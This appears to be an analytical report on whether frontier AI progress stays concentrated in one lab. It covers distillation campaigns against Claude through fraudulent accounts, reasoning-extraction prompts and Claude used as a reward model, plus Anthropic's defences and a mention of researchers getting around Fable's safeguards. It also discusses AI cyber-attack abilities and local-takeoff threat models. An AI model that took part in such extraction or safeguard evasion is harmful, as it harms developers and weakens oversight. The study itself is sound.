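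Part of a company's measured effect may come from another company's models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, and the regression counts the benefit as part of Microsoft's effect. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models in their definition of the company effect, so this is not an error, but a large effect need not reflect a method the company invented.

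The study provides little evidence about the companies whose secrets matter most here. Its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI correspond to roughly 9 to 13 times the efficiency of small developers, but none is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. A rough 95 percent interval for OpenAI runs from a fifth of small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times it.

Two other choices limit the scope of the result. The team excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. That removes the largest change of method of the period, though even with those models included, the formula would have missed the compute spent on reinforcement learning. When the team put them back, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The team also based its main result on a single test, MMLU-Pro. On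 contest mathematics, the only alternative it tried, shared progress was worth 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

Compute was probably still the largest single reason the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023. GPT-3 likewise owed its position to a bigger training run. The share of the improvement that secret methods could explain is much less certain than the headline percentage makes it seem.

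### A lead that others can see but not afford

When Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo Zero in 2017, he suggested that DeepMind was ahead because of Google's chips or expertise that nobody else had. The difference matters for local takeoff. Rivals may not know that a secret method exists, so they can't respond to it. They can see a compute lead coming from data centres and chip orders, and they know what they would have to buy to match it. A compute lead also grows only as fast as a company can raise money and obtain chips.

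But few organisations can afford enough compute to compete at the frontier. Cottier's study of GPT-3's followers found that compute was already the main obstacle for most groups when the final training run cost millions of dollars. As that cost rises, fewer organisations can compete, even if they have all read the same papers. Compute therefore tends to produce a small group of leaders, and a single leader only if one of them greatly outspends the others or a government cuts off the others' access to it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that Washington announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026.

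Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. They add that if compute grows more slowly, progress will have to come increasingly from better methods. Secret methods would then matter more than they did between 2022 and 2025.

### OpenAI's charge against DeepSeek

Through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, a follower gets some of the benefit of a leader's methods and compute without having either. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The disputes are about training on a competitor's outputs in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

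The first big dispute followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI claims DeepSeek distilled US models to gain an edge*.

DeepSeek denied to *Nature*'s referees that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The journal published DeepSeek's reply with the R1 paper in September 2025. In it, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3, the base model, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not added such answers deliberately.

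There is good reason to believe that DeepSeek didn't copy R1's reasoning from o1, since OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought and R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards alone. Neither fact shows where V3's general ability came from.

OpenAI raised the matter again in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI also described new methods of evading its defences.

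### Anthropic's accusations in 2026

Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had reached the model through resellers. It attributed the campaigns to them partly by matching technical data about the requests with the companies' staff and infrastructure.

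Besides collecting answers, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The volumes grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects the figures for five of them:

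| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. According to Anthropic, a fixed instruction in every request made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. Some laboratories also passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of similar large-scale distillation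 at the end of September.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's February charges when TechInformed covered them in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but AsiaOne reports that they made no concrete commitments. In October, EconoTimes reported that China's commerce ministry had called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

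By April, the White House had promised in a memorandum to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable, and a House committee had advanced a bill to list offenders publicly and authorise sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which describes both, supports stronger measures. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) saw the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

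### How much distillation helps

American laboratories benefit if governments treat their rivals' progress as copying, and Anthropic has used the campaigns to argue for chip export controls. Chinese companies benefit if their own engineers get the credit.

Officials and people closer to the work disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. In a September advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner considered it unlikely to be the primary factor, but said public information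 did not show how significant it was. Just Security likewise found that the public record did not show how central it was to any laboratory.

Anthropic's published figures are counts of exchanges, which are weak evidence of how much ability a student model gained. They can still show whether the campaigns were big enough to matter. If we assume 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total would be about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 was trained on. That is also 2,000 times as many as the 2023 imitation study used, so that study's disappointing results may not apply at this scale.

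More direct evidence comes from experiments in which the student had a good base model and access to the teacher's full reasoning. DeepSeek did this successfully when it fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's solutions. Anthropic ran its own test, which the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn described in 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on the software test SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8 percent when trained on summaries of the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, therefore gives some protection, but a follower can still learn a lot from what is still visible.

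These experiments show that distillation can work well on particular tasks, but not how many months it saves a follower. Nobody outside the accused companies can estimate that by comparing their models with versions trained without the copied data. An estimate would also have to cover more than a few popular benchmarks. According to ASIS International, the White House memorandum warned that distilled products can appear comparable to the originals on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, but do not reproduce their full abilities.

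Distillation also has limits that more data would not remove. It replaces some of the work of making training data, but the follower still has to train a base model and pay for the compute. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 of o1's answers to help train a Qwen model. According to AsiaOne, they were concerned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A company can surpass the model it copies by doing its own reinforcement learning, but it can't start copying until that model exists.

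### Models that nobody outside can query

Rivals also cannot distill a model until they can get answers from it, which they can't do while its developer keeps it internal. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that all the distillation campaigns it had found since February targeted its generally available models. It had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

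The date of release therefore matters much more for distillation than the date of discovery. MiniMax started copying a new model within a day of its launch, but could not have started before the launch. Any lead a laboratory has before release is added to the time the copying takes. If a laboratory had a much better model and used it only for its own research, rivals would have to find the method themselves, hire someone who knew it or steal it.

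Withholding one model does not protect abilities that related public models share. On the day OpenAI accused Moonshot, Ruberry also reported a warning from Anthropic that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says Z.ai had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. If both statements are right, Z.ai came close to the restricted Mythos at hacking partly by learning from models it could access.

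Companies can also make a public model harder to copy. Anthropic said in October that, by its own early estimate, new defences had cut the data distillers could harvest directly by 90 to 99 percent. It limited how new customers could manipulate the record of a conversation, blocked requests designed to extract reasoning and tightened the limits on accounts that kept trying. Distillers can also buy conversations that resellers have saved, which the estimate does not cover. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as hard to stop.

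Secrecy costs money, too. Distillers are paying customers, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away. Withholding a model from everyone costs far more, because sales help pay for the compute that keeps a company at the frontier. A laboratory could afford to keep its best model to itself for long only if the model was worth more for doing research than for selling, or if investors or a government covered the difference.

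## How far followers trailed the leaders in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the best open-weight and Chinese models usually performed about as well as the best American models from three to ten months earlier. The gap depends on which followers and tests an analyst chooses and how the analyst defines matching. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were closer to one another, and none of them held first place for much longer than seven months. All these comparisons leave out models at the leading laboratories that outsiders could not test.

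### Turning index scores into months

Several of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale for general capability. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. The index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model would score 50 percent. The slope s measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If s is 0.2, a model 5 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73 percent. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from many models' results, so it can place a model on the scale without a score from every benchmark.

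A model's score can be used to estimate how many months it trailed the leader. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, has 157.3 points in Epoch AI's data. That is above the 156.2 of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months earlier on 5 February, but below the 158.6 of GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier on 5 March. Kimi K3's score lies 48 percent of the way between theirs, so a straight line puts OpenAI at that level around 18 February, 4.9 months before Kimi K3's release. The estimate is rough because Kimi K3's 90 percent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which is about two months in either direction at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

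This gap is *backward-looking*. It measures how long ago the frontier reached the performance that the follower has just reached. A *forward-looking* gap is the time followers will need to match today's best model, which nobody can measure until it happens. The two can differ a lot. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models in July 2026 were about 6 months behind looking backward, but they would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until March 2027, 11 months later.

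### Seven estimates and why they differ

Epoch AI published four of the estimates below. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The two for public and private benchmarks come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by a team that runs one of them.

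| Followers | Tests | Date | Gap behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General index | October 2025 | 3 months, averaged since January 2023 |
| Open-weight models | General index | May 2026 | 4 months, averaged since January 2026 |
| Open-weight models | Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Open-weight models | AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
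| Open-weight models | Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models | General index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Chinese models and open-weight models are different groups, although they now overlap heavily. Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months for Chinese models and three for open-weight models, using the same index over nearly the same years. Much of the difference comes from Meta, an American company that made the best open-weight models until 2024. Its Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a few weeks in summer 2024, which closed the open-weight gap while Chinese models were still behind. *How far behind are open models?* also measured the gap for Chinese open-weight models alone, and found that it was notably larger before Llama 3.1 and about the same afterwards.

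The estimated lag also depends on the definition of matching. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. It resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the scores, and counts a match if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring a higher score outright raises the May 2026 estimate from four months to six. The rise from three months to four is not good evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, because the two studies averaged in different ways and the earlier estimate was uncertain. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, and Epoch AI gave it a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

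Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private tests. For each benchmark, the team measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, usually a multiple of 5 percent, to when an open-weight model did. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was the first open-weight model to pass several scores that o1-preview had first passed 4.3 months earlier. The gap was smallest around that time and has grown since on both public and private tests.

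Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, and the team suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more. The team expects the gap on real work to be larger still. The private tests are probably the better guide to general ability, but their estimate of eight to ten months may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models on third-party servers, where faulty settings can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics tests.

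In cyber skills, followers trailed by more on long tasks than on short ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it only matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

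But GLM-5.2 was cheaper to run. It cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models solved every time. Epoch AI's later estimate, in *Open-weight models*, is for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The same page gives a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI measures cyber skill partly by *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete, in hours of expert work. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader four to seven months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its follower can. If time horizons doubled every eight months, as AISI previously estimated, the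 leader's tasks would be only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long.

### The argument over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and Moonshot promised to publish them by 27 July. The day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027.

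Some evidence supported this view. People who compared web pages built by different models preferred Kimi K3's to those of every American model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, rated Kimi K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out only 37 and 7 days before it.

Harder tests gave a different picture. The mathematics and web-design results below come from The Decoder, and the network result from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

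| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Web-page design, rated by users | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 157.3 | 162.5 (Fable 5) |
| Hardest level of the FrontierMath test | About 39% | Close to 90% |
| Simulated network attack, average progress through 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |

On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 calculated a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. He attributed the difference to the choice of tests. Short programming problems and *agentic* tasks, in which a model uses software to get a job done, make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. Moonshot's own comparison had a similar slant, with 24 of its 35 benchmarks covering vision or agentic tasks and none covering cyber skills or advanced mathematics. Even so, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the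 35.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind the frontier, with six months as his best guess. He noted that its preliminary index score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He also cited AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that Kimi K3's base model was about eight months behind. Mowshowitz thought the model's later training was closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. Moonshot, the model's developer, said that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

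By the same interpolation of Epoch AI's scores, Moonshot gained roughly a month on the leaders between April and July. Its previous model, Kimi K2.6, was about six months behind at its release in April. Axios presented the July launch as a sudden collapse of the lead because CAISI had estimated in April that the newest model from DeepSeek, a different company, was eight months behind. The interpolation puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released four days after Kimi K2.6, about nine months behind. Moonshot's new model caught up fully in web design and a few other skills. Eight days after its launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6.

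### The gap among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Rivals with large budgets of their own matched each other faster. The table lists most of the models that took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index between March 2025 and April 2026, with the time before a model from another company scored higher:

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | First rival model to pass it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
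| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | o3 | 16 days |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.2 months |
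| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |

OpenAI led most of the time, for seven months in 2025 and again for six months from December, but often by tiny margins. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored within 0.2 points of o3, so the lag behind the original o3 was closer to three months than seven. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro after eight weeks.

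These differences are smaller than the errors in the scores, and later data can reverse them. In the May 2026 version of the index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, which would have made it the best model in the world when it came out in February. In the August version it scored 154.6, below GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December. The two-point revision equals almost two months of progress at the frontier, so we cannot tell from the index who led in any particular month.

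By this measure, Google fell well behind in mid-2026. At the start of August, its best score was still February's 154.6, about eight months behind the frontier. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, at 156.4, both scored higher than every Google model on the list.

Google recovered from an eight-month lag within three months. Its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October, according to that company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). By 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead again, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), but the three companies were close together. A laboratory's place at any moment depends partly on how recently it released a model, so its lag in months can overstate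 how long it needs to catch up.

Models with similar index scores can still differ on practical work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's index in November, but when Epoch AI's staff graded them by hand on tasks from their own work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview and its rivals

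Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the gain in finding them was less clear.

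OpenAI released a comparable model, GPT-5.5, on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI named both models as among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, but did not say which was better at exploiting flaws, so Anthropic may have stayed ahead in that skill for longer. The two were close in general capability. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, and scaling01 estimated about 161 for Mythos Preview, which has no official score.

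Sixteen days is too short to train a frontier model in response to an announcement, so OpenAI must already have been developing GPT-5.5, and it reached a similar level independently. An advance equal to seven months of normal progress therefore gave Anthropic a public lead of perhaps two weeks over its strongest rival.

By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's simulated network attack. Kimi K3 also completed it, in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best models. When tested on exploiting 41 real flaws, the strongest models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about half the time, and Kimi K3 never did.

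GLM-5.3 is the best candidate for an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview. At the end of September, nearly six months after Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months is only loosely consistent with this. Six to seven months before mid-October is March or April, so GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview or only the models just before it.

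The frontier had advanced by then. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest test network in every completed run. The network was well secured, though it had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra access. Only eight months earlier, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat AISI's much easier network.

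### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models from two companies overturned the same long-standing assumption in computer science, about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every combination of values takes up to 2^n attempts.

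The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work by a constant factor. An algorithm refutes it by running in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent o(n) grows more slowly than n, as n/log n does. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, and those results lost their support.

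OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

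That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so Anthropic's model could not have learned the answer from it. Both laboratories had unreleased models that could produce a result people had failed to find for decades, and they reached it at nearly the same time. The timing is less surprising if both were trying their models on the best-known open problems. Still, each company could have reached the result without the other, and OpenAI's secrecy about its model did not keep the result exclusive for long.

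### OpenAI's jump in pretraining

A third advance of 2026 is harder to compare across companies. *Pretraining* is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on its own computer code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The evaluation group METR found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

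Extra compute alone is an unlikely explanation. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, for loss to fall seven times faster in percentage terms, the factor by which compute grows each year would have to be raised to the seventh power. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow about 16,000-fold (4^7) a year. If the curve measures the same thing throughout, better methods or data must account for much of the change.

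OpenAI's record cannot show whether Anthropic and Google made the same jump. Loss depends on the test text, and OpenAI tested on private code, so rivals' losses on other text would not be comparable. The released models provide only indirect evidence, but it does not suggest that OpenAI had gained a large lead. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's index scores were rising by 18 points a year even without Mythos Preview, compared with 14 for OpenAI. In November, Fable 5.2 tied with GPT-6.2 Astra.

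But a better base model takes months to become a product, so if OpenAI made its largest gains late in 2026, they would not yet appear in any public score. OpenAI also wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This is the only one of the three cases in which a company may have had a large advance that its rivals lacked, and public evidence cannot confirm or rule that out.

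### What the published gaps leave out

A backward-looking gap cannot show a sudden leap by the leader, because it measures only how long ago the frontier passed the follower's present level. If Anthropic had released a model years ahead of its time the day after Kimi K3 came out, Kimi K3 would still have been 4.9 months behind by this measure. The gap would grow only later, as followers took longer than usual to reach the new level. The difference in ability on a given date is the better measure for detecting a local takeoff, but it also requires knowing how capable the leader's best model is.

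The public indexes leave out some of the leaders' models. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that its estimate of the gap may be too small because closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Anthropic's employees, for example, could use Mythos Preview, or an earlier version of it, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public first got a model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after the employees.

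Safety testing and government intervention also delay releases, which makes a follower that releases immediately look closer to a leader that waits. Fortune reported that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first. Labs could go through a voluntary 30-day review with the White House, but Moonshot did not do so for Kimi K3, according to thezvi. In July, scaling01 suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably already trained much stronger models and were holding them back, but he had no direct evidence.

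Measured in months, the known delays before public release have not clearly grown. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it and o3 four months after announcing it. These examples are too few to establish a trend and have different starting points, and companies seldom disclose when a model first worked.

But each month of delay now covers more progress. At the 2023 pace of about 6 index points a year, GPT-4's seven-month delay amounted to 3.5 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the three and a half months between Mythos Preview's first use by staff and Fable 5's release amounted to about 4. Measured in index points, Anthropic's employees therefore had about as large a head start over the public in 2026 as OpenAI's had in 2022, though it lasted half as long.

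## What the cases show about local and distributed AI progress

In these cases, the originator's strongest rival matched each large advance in not much more than a year. Some of the advances were larger than Hanson's view suggests, but so far he has been right that no project gets far ahead. This is less certain to hold if an AI does most of the work of designing its successor, the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

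### A scorecard from 2023

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, scores predictions that the two men made between 2008 and 2013. For each prediction, it compares how surprised a believer in each man's view would have been by what happened next.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
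| Would AI arrive before computer simulations of scanned human brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Could AI systems easily exchange what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs converged | Hanson |
| Would one project's improvements help other projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Would algorithms matter much more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Could a good design do without accumulated human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |
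| Would progress come from a handful of big insights? | Yes, about ten or fewer | No, mostly from many small ones | Leans towards Hanson |

According to the post, Hanson did slightly better overall, although the result could range from a tie to a clear win depending on how much weight each question gets.

Hanson was most clearly right about compute. Yudkowsky estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes AlexNet and GPT-3.

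The questions about sharing matter most for local takeoff. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside each project because competing projects used incompatible designs. Instead, nearly everyone adopted the transformer, so a better way to train transformers can improve a rival's model too.

Commenters disputed several verdicts. Some pointed out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, and that two language models cannot directly combine what they have learned unless they started from the same parameters. This objection is reasonable, but the large distillation campaigns of 2026 suggest that a follower can get much of the benefit by training on another model's answers. Another commenter thought the post had misread Yudkowsky's claim about improvements, and that he meant an AI rewriting itself rather than people reading one another's papers. If that is right, the last fifteen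 years were not a test of his claim.

Others thought Hanson had been judged too leniently. He admired Cyc because he expected AI to need a great deal of separately built knowledge and skill, so a single network trained on web text should have surprised him. On compute, one commenter suggested that researchers in 2008 might have made more progress with today's papers than with today's chips.

The verdict in the last row of the table now looks doubtful. It rests partly on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. But Gundlach and colleagues later attributed most of the efficiency gains they could measure to two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Hanson has been more accurate about how advances spread than about how large they are.

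### Christiano and the crowded field

By 2021 Yudkowsky's main opponent was Paul Christiano, the AI alignment researcher who had led the 2017 work on human feedback. He expected AI to transform the world, but gradually. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their dispute, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

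His argument depends on how many people are working on a problem. In a field with little investment, one clever team can find a large improvement that nobody else has looked for, but in a crowded field somebody will usually have found and sold a slightly worse version earlier. In a September 2021 conversation published as a transcript, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky agreed to call the two pictures "innovation" and "industry". Christiano thought inventions start small and become more like industries before they have large effects.

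Yudkowsky replied that a nearly complete invention can have almost no effect. In an earlier conversation that month, he and Christiano discussed the first nuclear reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it succeeded. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have not got 10 percent of the way to the Moon. Yudkowsky argued that smooth progress in the underlying technology does not guarantee smooth progress in what it can do.

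Go was a hard case for Christiano. He noted that computer Go had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale. DeepMind rated its best program about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five, which put Go eleven years ahead of schedule. Christiano's best guess was ten years ahead, because some of the gain came from using more computing power during play and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences. He attributed the jump to how little effort had gone into Go before, and expected fewer such jumps once AI attracted hundreds of billions of dollars.

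Spending has since reached that range, and the estimates for later advances are mostly smaller:

| Advance | Year | Size, in time at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | About 3 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | About 2 years, and probably more at large scale |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | About 10 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 11 months |
| Reasoning training | 2024–25 | About 1 year |
| Claude Mythos Preview, exploiting software flaws | 2026 | 7 months |

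This fits Christiano's prediction, but the evidence is weak. The estimates come from different people using different methods, and the GPT-3 figure is little more than a guess. Progress has also sped up, so seven months in 2026 covers more of it than seven months did in 2012. Jumps of about a year still happen even in a very crowded field, though no jump on the list since 2020 is nearly as large as AlphaGo Zero's.

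Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on. Early in 2022 they settled on whether an AI could win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than 16. A win would favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of at least 2, enough to raise an undecided observer's confidence in it from 50 percent to 67.

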